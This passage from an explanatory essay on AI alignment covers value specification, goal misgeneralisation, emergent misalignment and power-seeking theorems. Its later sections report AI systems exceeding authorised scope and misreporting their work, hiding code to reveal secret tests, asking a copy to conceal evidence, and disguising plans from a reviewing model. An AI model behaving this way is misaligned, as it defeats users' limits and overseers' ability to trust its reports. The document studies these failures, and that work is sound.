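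The experiment is good evidence that people can give confident, sincere and false explanations of their preferences. It tested quick choices between strangers' faces, which are very different from deep moral commitments, and people would be more likely to notice a switch in something they cared about. But a designer who simply asked people what they valued and wrote down the answers would still include some false explanations.

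### Pointing the machine at what people would want

If people can't state their values, designers could give the machine a procedure for working them out. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed making its goal humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The machine would predict what people would want under better conditions ("extrapolated") and follow those predicted wishes where they agree ("coherent").

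The proposal starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that satisfied her present desires would give her cake, while one that predicted what she would want on reflection might help her stop craving it. The proposal also leaves room for moral progress. If people in 1700 had permanently installed their morality in a powerful machine, the machine would still be enforcing views that almost everyone now rejects.

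But to follow this goal, a machine would have to do several things that nobody knows how to do:

- Extract a person's values from a brain that contains several conflicting systems of valuation.
- Predict how those values would change with more knowledge and reflection. The result may depend on which facts the person learns first and who they talk to. Yudkowsky's description includes people having "grown up farther together", and Muehlhauser and Helm thought this condition especially hard to defend.
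- Combine the results. Designers would have to decide whose values count, and nobody knows how far people would agree even after a great deal of reflection.
- Complete the calculation with the computing power available, and without doing unacceptable harm along the way. One worry is that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.
- Keep the resulting goal unchanged as the machine improves itself, even though the prediction may contain mistakes.

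Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that neuroscience would help researchers extract a utility function from people. If the brain's deliberate system is more consistent than its habits, researchers might be able to read the function from that system alone. However, trusting deliberation over habit is already a judgement about which of a person's desires should count. Extrapolated volition replaces a long list of values with a procedure, but designers still have to make value judgements when they write the procedure.

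### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

Many people respond to these stories by saying that a machine clever enough to rewire everyone's brain would surely know that they didn't want it to. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine that can't tell the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a dopamine drip must be badly confused. It would be equally confused about many other things, he argued, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

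Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in 2013 that a superintelligent genie might know exactly what people meant and not care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to Loosemore, applies this to the dopamine drip. The machine would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because they had not programmed it to pursue what they had intended.

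MIRI's research agenda compared this with how people treat evolution. Natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraception is wrong. They understand the process that made them and feel no obligation to serve its "purpose".

Bensinger thought that programming a machine to do what its makers mean would leave the problem unsolved, because the programmers have to write that instruction before the machine is intelligent enough to understand it. They would need to define "what we mean" in code, and if they defined it badly, the machine would pursue the bad definition. It might later become intelligent enough to see the mistake, but it would have no reason to correct it. The programmers also cannot ask the finished superintelligence how to write the code it will start from.

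This is a good reply to Loosemore if programmers write the goal first and the machine learns about the world afterwards. But companies build language models in the opposite order. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which includes a great deal about what people want, and the company then trains it to behave in a particular way.

### What language models changed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that this should have made MIRI more optimistic. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also expected difficulty with an intermediate problem, getting a machine to give an explicit, usable judgement of how good an outcome is.

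Barnett thought GPT-4 could already do this nearly as well as an average person. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant by their instructions, not just what they literally said. As evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard, Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also pointed out that Soares had called the story of Mickey's broom "pretty realistic". Barnett did not expect language models to fail like the broom. He concluded that the complexity of value shows that machines must learn human values instead of having programmers write them by hand, but that it is little evidence of how hard it is to make AI safe.

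Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of value mattered because designers have to get something complicated into the machine's preferences, and they have no reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need ball bearings, but lacking them isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

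Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise. He accepted another participant's summary, which was that if a language model can judge outcomes, designers no longer need to put a long description of human values into the machine, only a short instruction to ask the language model what is good.

A critic answered that designers could just as easily tell the system to phone a random person and ask them, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. Someone else defended Barnett, saying the person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its information.

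The defence solves the problem of speed but not that of strong optimisation. A random person can judge most ordinary outcomes quite well, but a powerful optimiser searching for outcomes that the judge rates highly could find ones that exploit the judge's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues' models did with their proxies. Soares told Barnett something similar, that values have to hold up under much more optimisation than answering ethical questions involves. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and that MIRI's early essays had not demanded it. He may be right about the essays, but how good a judge must be depends on how hard a machine searches for the judge's mistakes.

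Barnett also has a good case about what MIRI expected. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language ability like GPT-4's so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". People have had several years to use machines' understanding of English for safety, but would have had almost no time if machines had learned to understand it only just before they became able to take over.

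People still disagree about whether developers can make a system care about the values it understands. One defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but not against bad preferences. A system can be excellent at economics and astronomy without valuing human welfare. A critic replied that developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise bad behaviour as well as false beliefs. That reply works only if training on behaviour also gives a system the intended goal.

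Vojta Kovařík, who interpreted MIRI's argument the way MIRI did, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals and behave well even in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for instance, developers could, without separate filters, make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules.

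### Stating limits in plain language

AI companies now describe what they want in natural language and depend on models to understand it. Anthropic sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models in a document called a constitution. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The constitution gives reasons for its guidance and leaves much to the model's judgement, though it contains a few absolute prohibitions. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so a user can't override a limit that OpenAI has set.

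Neither document is a utility function, and both would have been useless to the Golem Genie. A rule such as "stay within what the user has authorised" doesn't define "authorised", but a language model can usually apply it to situations that nobody listed in advance. If someone asks the model to tidy a folder, it can work out that they probably haven't authorised it to delete their other files.

Finding out how reliably models follow such rules is harder, and the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's tests included a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own work with Codex, its coding tool.

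The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in a narrower area. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. The institute stressed that no real systems were attacked in its tests. Both findings could be correct, since a model might behave better in everyday programming and worse when its task involves hacking. An overall improvement in following limits is therefore weak evidence of improvement on any particular kind of task.

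OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The model was meant to handle more complex work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it went beyond its task without checking with the user, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. According to Mint, it also used external tools when this was unsafe.

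Nobody has suggested that the model failed because it couldn't understand "authorised". Jain said the new version was less prone to "laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to get past obstacles sometimes treats a limit on its authority as another obstacle. That would resemble Muehlhauser and Helm's example of a rule placed outside the goal, although the tests don't show that finishing tasks was the model's final goal.

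The inaccurate reports are also worrying because a user who gives a model more freedom can watch less of what it does, and so relies more on its reports. If those are wrong, the user may not discover that the model has exceeded its limits.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name them, so it is difficult to judge how serious the problem was. OpenAI's staff found the faults before release and chose not to release the model. In this case people could still compare the model's behaviour with what they had asked for, and the model was not powerful enough to stop them from acting on what they found.

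## Why training does not settle what a system aims at

If designers can't write a goal down, they could try to teach it by showing a system examples of what they want and rewarding it for matching them. This is roughly how companies get language models to behave well. But any set of examples fits many different goals, so a system can do everything right in training and still have learned a goal that makes it do something its designers don't want in a situation the examples didn't cover.

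### How many rules fit the same examples

Suppose that three yes-or-no features describe every situation a machine could meet, so there are eight possible situations, and that its designers want it to learn which ones are good. A rule has to mark each situation as good or bad, which makes 2^8 = 256 possible rules. If the designers label five of the situations, 2^3 = 8 rules agree with every label and disagree with one another about the remaining three. With N possible situations, n of them labelled, the number of rules that fit is

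2^(N − n)

Real situations have far more than three features. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 of them, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Nobody could label enough pictures to rule out all but one of these ways.

Machines learn anyway, because every learning method favours some rules over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. The networks that learned to add from a tiny share of the possible sums had a bias towards simple patterns, which helped them do so. Designers choose the examples but usually know much less about the bias, and can't be sure it favours the goal they had in mind.

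### The dispute about smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an unconditional love for humans. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result permanently into more powerful machines. These machines would find human happiness rewarding and unhappiness unpleasant. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

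Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the story contradictory because its machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine would have no trouble telling the two apart. What mattered was which of them it would count as a smile. He later illustrated this with a set of labelled pictures, which two rules fit equally well:

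| Picture | Label in training | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Frowning person | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Cat, boat or car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley face | Never shown | Not a smile | Smile |

Rule A seems obviously right to people because they know what they want the machine to do, but that knowledge isn't in the pictures. The mistake also wouldn't show up early, because the machine can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has a chance to correct it. By the time it can make them, the disapproval of a few programmers would carry very little weight against trillions of tiny smiles.

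Hibbard (2006) replied in the same exchange that people constantly rely on classifying things as others do to know what other people mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus if its designers rewarded it for agreeing with people, and that people very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. By then he had given up on a fixed, built-in recogniser and wanted the machine to keep learning. He wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

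Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same fault. A machine that learns from people's agreement might mass-produce objects that resemble, by its own standards, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness". Even a perfect smile recogniser would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it could surgically fix people's faces into permanent smiles. One reader of the essay added that the machine would have reason to behave well until then just to deceive its programmers, since the smiles it could earn honestly were trivial in number compared with those it could make later.

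Hibbard was largely right about recognition. Current language models can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. But the consensus he relied on is clearest for ordinary cases, and a powerful machine would search for unusual ones where it overestimates human agreement. The chat models did the same with their over-optimised reward models. His proposal also needs the machine to aim at what it recognises, and rewarding it for agreement doesn't guarantee that it will.

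### The tank story

Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the danger of learning from examples with a famous story from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks and then with tanks behind the trees. The network learned to tell the two sets apart, even in photographs it hadn't seen before, but it failed when the researchers took more pictures in the same forest. Someone finally noticed that they had photographed the empty forest on a cloudy day and the tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks.

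Muehlhauser and Helm inferred that the same coincidence can appear in both the training and test examples, so a machine can learn the coincidence instead of the intended goal without the testers noticing. They concluded that a goal must be explicit to be safe, but the same paper argues that nobody knows how to state human values explicitly.

The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects dozens of versions, found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on whether it happened in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or a fault in developing the film. One person remembers hearing it in 1984 as a story about pigeons. Yudkowsky's version reverses the weather, and he warns that he never found a source.

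The story has a real project behind it. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the reports, and neither he nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on such a system at about that time and suggesting that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have found out whether he was right, and the essay suggests that people came to retell his idea as fact.

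*Detecting Tanks* points out that the Dreyfus brothers called the tank story a "legend" in a 1992 article. Muehlhauser and Helm quote from a later retelling that omits the word.

Better documented cases are less dramatic. Minsky recalled a friend whose machine seemed able to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students, until Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores had different notes in one corner of the page. In a 2011 study that the essay cites, a program recognised cars with 57% accuracy in one collection of pictures but only 36% in another. It had learned about its own collection as well as about cars. The essay argues that modern networks would be unlikely to make the tank mistake, because developers train them on huge, varied collections and alter the brightness of the pictures.

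### An agent that controls its own reward

Designers can also use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards instead of labelled examples. The reward is supposed to track good outcomes, but it reaches the agent through a physical channel that a capable agent might control.

A cleaning robot might get a point for every minute its camera shows a clean floor. It would earn perhaps 50 points an hour by cleaning, because the floor sometimes gets dirty. It could earn all 60 by putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. If the robot has learned to maximise its points, the photograph is the better plan. Researchers call this wireheading.

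Muehlhauser and Helm cite two 2011 papers, one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau and the other by Daniel Dewey, which argue that a pure reinforcement learner can have goals only about its reward, not about the state of the world, such as a clean floor. More intelligence would not help, since a more intelligent robot would sooner find a way to get its reward without cleaning the floor.

It isn't obvious how dangerous such an agent would be. Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that it could become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. An agent that did understand its own hardware would have reason to defend the photograph against anyone who tried to take it down.

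### Learning which utility function is right

Dewey proposed an agent that does not treat reward as its goal. It holds a probability distribution over many possible utility functions and updates it as evidence comes in. It then scores each plan by averaging over what might happen and over what might turn out to be valuable:

value of a plan = Σ_h P(h | plan) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes. P(h | plan) is the probability of that history if the agent follows the plan. Each U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that it is the right one, given that history.

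Suppose a kitchen robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants soup and a 40% chance of curry. It makes excellent curry, worth 10 to someone who wants it, and mediocre soup, worth 6. The wrong dish is worth nothing.

| Plan | If every statement counts as evidence | If statements made under pressure don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Make soup without asking | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Make curry without asking | 4.0 | 4.0 |
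| Ask, then make what the owner wants | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Pressure the owner into saying "curry", then make it | 10.0 | 4.0 |

A robot that is unsure of its goal has a good reason to ask, because it can gain by learning more about that goal, whereas the reward-seeking robot has nothing to gain from finding out what people really wanted. But under the rule in the middle column, the unsure robot does even better by manipulating the answer.

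The open question in Dewey's proposal is therefore how to specify P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about values. Designers have to write this rule even if they can't write down what people value. Observations can't correct a bad rule about values the way they correct a bad rule for predicting the weather, because the rule itself determines what each observation means. One possible rule is Hibbard's suggestion that human agreement should decide, but it works only if the machine can't easily produce that agreement.

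### Agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a completely accurate reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. But when the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent generally ignored it.

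The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it was still good at the game. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from an ordinary failure in which a system stops doing anything sensible. Under their formal test, an agent has misgeneralised if it scores badly in the new situation, but its behaviour would be more probable if it were pursuing some goal than if it were a mindless machine.

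The CoinRun agent's behaviour is almost the opposite of wireheading. The cleaning robot pursues only its reward, whereas this agent ran past the coin it was rewarded for reaching. Nobody could have predicted from the reward alone which of these would happen.

Other tests in the same study show that the learning method influences which goal an agent learns when more than one fits its training. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had apparently learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines, though both goals fitted its training perfectly. In another maze, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test. There, the agents usually collected every key before opening the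 remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

Different parts of an agent may learn different wrong goals. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions had learned to use moving right as a proxy for the coin, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to use a particular place.

The remedy for CoinRun was to move the coin in a small share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in one of Langosco's mazes, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers varied the goal's position quite widely.

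More varied training helps when designers know what to vary. Here they knew because they had created the ambiguity themselves. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that requires less of designers. The agent kept learning on levels where the coin had moved and, without any information about reward on those levels, still learned to pursue the coin.

### The evolution analogy

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Food and love are easier to pursue than fitness and give more frequent feedback, and for most of human history pursuing them led to fitness anyway.

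Yudkowsky and Soares use the same analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Natural selection, like the training of a neural network, tunes a mind by its results. It produced very capable minds that don't share its "goal", as MIRI's example of contraception showed, and nothing in people's behaviour before contraception existed would have revealed this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI system to end up with similarly strange preferences, which diverge from what its developers wanted once it has new options.

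Hibbard had used evolution to make the opposite point in his 2006 email, citing it as an example of reinforcement learning that works, since it had produced human intelligence. Both observations are correct, and together they suggest that capability is easier to select for than a particular goal.

Critics of the analogy stress how much more control developers have. Natural selection acts only on situations that have occurred, so it could not correct how humans would respond to contraceptives before contraceptives existed. Developers can invent situations, test a model in them and train it again, as the researchers did by moving the coin. Evolution also shapes minds only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, while training adjusts the network itself after every batch of examples. Finally, human evolution is a single case, and other processes may turn out differently.

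These are good reasons not to treat the analogy as a forecast, but it still shows that a mind need not end up wanting what its training selected for. Developers can correct only the reactions they think to test, and only while the system is still weak enough to retrain. The analogy also gives very little evidence of how harmful the resulting goals would be. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claims about power and strong optimisation to conclude that goals that are "not exactly what we wanted" would lead to everyone's death.

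### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can generalise from training in strange ways. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a well-behaved OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humans.

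Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a benign purpose, such as a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that these models did not show the same effect. The insecure code was nearly identical with or without the benign request, so the models had apparently learned something from what the code implied about its author.

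One explanation is that the model already contains patterns for many kinds of character, and that training on careless or malicious code strengthens a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this and found a pattern of internal activity that was shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training and existed before any of them. When the researchers blocked the pattern during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose the more strongly they added it, up to 45.4%.

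*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that developers trained in earlier. The security-course result is hard to explain this way, because similar code should do similar damage. But Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody has compared them properly.

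Either way, the model could have learned to write bad code and otherwise stayed the same, which would have fitted the training examples about as well. *Follow the Gradient* cites research suggesting that a broad change in character is more stable than this narrow change and fits the data slightly better. The inductive bias of a language model may therefore favour the broad change.

Emergent misalignment is better established than its measured rates. Domingues and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using at most about fifty questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and for relying on another AI model to judge the answers. The resulting rates depend heavily on the choice of judge and questions, and may count confused answers as malicious. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets. Models trained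 on matching harmless answers showed almost no effect, so emergent misalignment was not just a product of the test questions. But models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

The experiments also differ from ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that companies don't train a finished model on one narrow kind of data, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. Partial remedies also exist. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a large open model on risky financial data raised its rate of misalignment from zero to 40.7%, and pushing its internal activity towards honesty lowered it to 21–24%.

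Anthropic's November 2025 study came closer to real practice and found that reward hacking could spread to other misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues list it as a case of emergent misalignment that came from a company's production reinforcement learning, not from examples chosen for being bad. If a model learns more from a faulty coding test than how to pass it, developers have a much stronger reason to fix such tests.

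### When a model cheats on its test

Reward hacking had become common enough by mid-2026 to spoil measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

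| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

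The cheating doesn't show what the model was ultimately aiming for. It may have learned to pursue high scores for their own sake, or merely picked up tricks that had worked before. METR notes that the wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. But a model that can extract the expected answer is capable of understanding the task. A few weeks later, agents from the same generation of OpenAI systems as GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face during a test.

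METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, had monitored its use inside the company, and had shared the incidents it found. If these methods caught cheating, they would probably also catch something worse. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of OpenAI's incidents already suggested this, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

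As with the two smile rules, "don't cheat" and "don't get caught cheating" lead to the same behaviour whenever developers can catch the cheating, so training that punishes only detected cheating can't separate them. Developers need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or internal activity, and that evidence stops being reliable if they train the model to make it look good. One caveat to METR's reassurance is that OpenAI had the right to approve the post, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

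### What training can already fix

There is also good evidence that training can correct bad behaviour, and that the corrections generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a short paper on each method before trying it, and trained a small open model for about half an hour per attempt. The score combined results from three to five public tests and fell to zero if any result failed to improve.

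The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the automated researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which fits the lesson of CoinRun.

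Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 experienced human researchers. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the automated method, because the humans had one attempt each, while the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Still, an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

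In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. About 2,400 examples raised the model's score in the provocative conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If narrow bad training can spread through a model's behaviour, a modest amount of good training may too.

Critics of the argument can fairly cite these results against the claim that training never reaches beyond its examples. However, in runs on flattery with the full set-up, the best methods closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. They could also measure only faults that somebody had already described and built tests for. The automated researchers therefore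 have nothing to improve on when a fault appears only in more capable systems, or only during days of independent work.

The tests also had to reveal the fault. The small models had little ability to recognise a test and behave better during it. For the larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware that it was being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on being able to measure that awareness.

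Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers themselves had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those attempts. Most were reruns of an unchanged method to get a luckier score, which one of the researchers described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases the system tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI model that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues note that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or manipulate the tests.

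## Why many different goals lead to seeking power and avoiding shutdown

A system can learn the wrong goal and still be harmless, like the agent that collected useless keys in a maze. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that a capable system with a wrong goal would come into conflict with people. Whatever its final goal, a system can usually achieve more by staying switched on, keeping that goal and controlling more resources. People may want to switch it off, change its goal or use those resources themselves.

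### What helps with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their utility functions, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. He called them "drives", a word Bostrom thought misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. Bostrom's 2012 list of such tendencies has five items, each with exceptions.

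Self-preservation is the most familiar example. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. But a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as another copy keeps pursuing the same goal.

For software, Bostrom therefore considered keeping the goal more fundamental than survival. As with Häggström's paperclip maximiser, a new goal would usually mean achieving less of the present one. Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might change its goal anyway:

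- Others will only make deals with it if they can see that it values keeping its promises for their own sake.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but it is less reassuring about a machine that ranks plans by how many paperclips they lead to, because it would still give a low rank to any plan that involved giving up the goal of making paperclips.

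Bostrom's third item is greater intelligence, which helps an agent make better decisions. But thinking and learning take time and resources, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need to do little of either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but whether it is worth having depends on the agent's position. For example, handloom weavers had good reason to oppose mechanical looms, which produced cloth more efficiently but made the weavers' skills worthless.

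Seeking resources, the last item, threatens people most directly. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, so having more of them would help with almost any goal. Bostrom thought this could apply even to a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet. It could use material from elsewhere to build computers for planning and defences for the planet, and it might need only one self-copying space probe to start collecting that material. But an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it has no easy way to do so, or if its rivals already hold everything within reach.

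### The simplest model

Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose from n others. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, and only one of them is shutdown. So, ignoring ties,

probability that the best outcome requires staying on = n/(n + 1)

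| Outcomes available by staying on (n) | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The agent in this model avoids shutdown only because shutdown is unlikely to be the outcome it likes best, not because it values being switched on.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose among the 99 outcomes that staying on makes possible. If staying on led to one of them at random, the agent would compare the utility of shutdown with the average of the other 99 utilities. If the distribution of utilities is symmetric, either one is equally likely to be higher, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on falls from 99% to 50%.

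In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves more generally that in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, randomly selected desires are equally likely to favour either act. But he finds that a rational agent with random desires tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to pick acts that give it more choices later. The n/(n + 1) model is an example of the last tendency. Gallow finds no separate tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement, so these are convergent only where they keep choices open.

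### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that act over many steps. They used Markov decision processes, models in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each action leads to a new state with a known probability, and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is the way of choosing actions that earns the most reward. They defined the power of a state s as

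power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would earn starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ, as in the AIXI formula. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

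Their theorems are about rearranging which states get which rewards in any reward function, and do not require random goals. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3 and the three other possible final states have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to arrange these four rewards, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six. In the other 18, or 75%, the agent does better by staying on.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of rewards across states as the second. They also showed that, for most arrangements, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will not settle permanently in any given state if it could settle in others instead. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can't leave, so these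 agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is the better strategy under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

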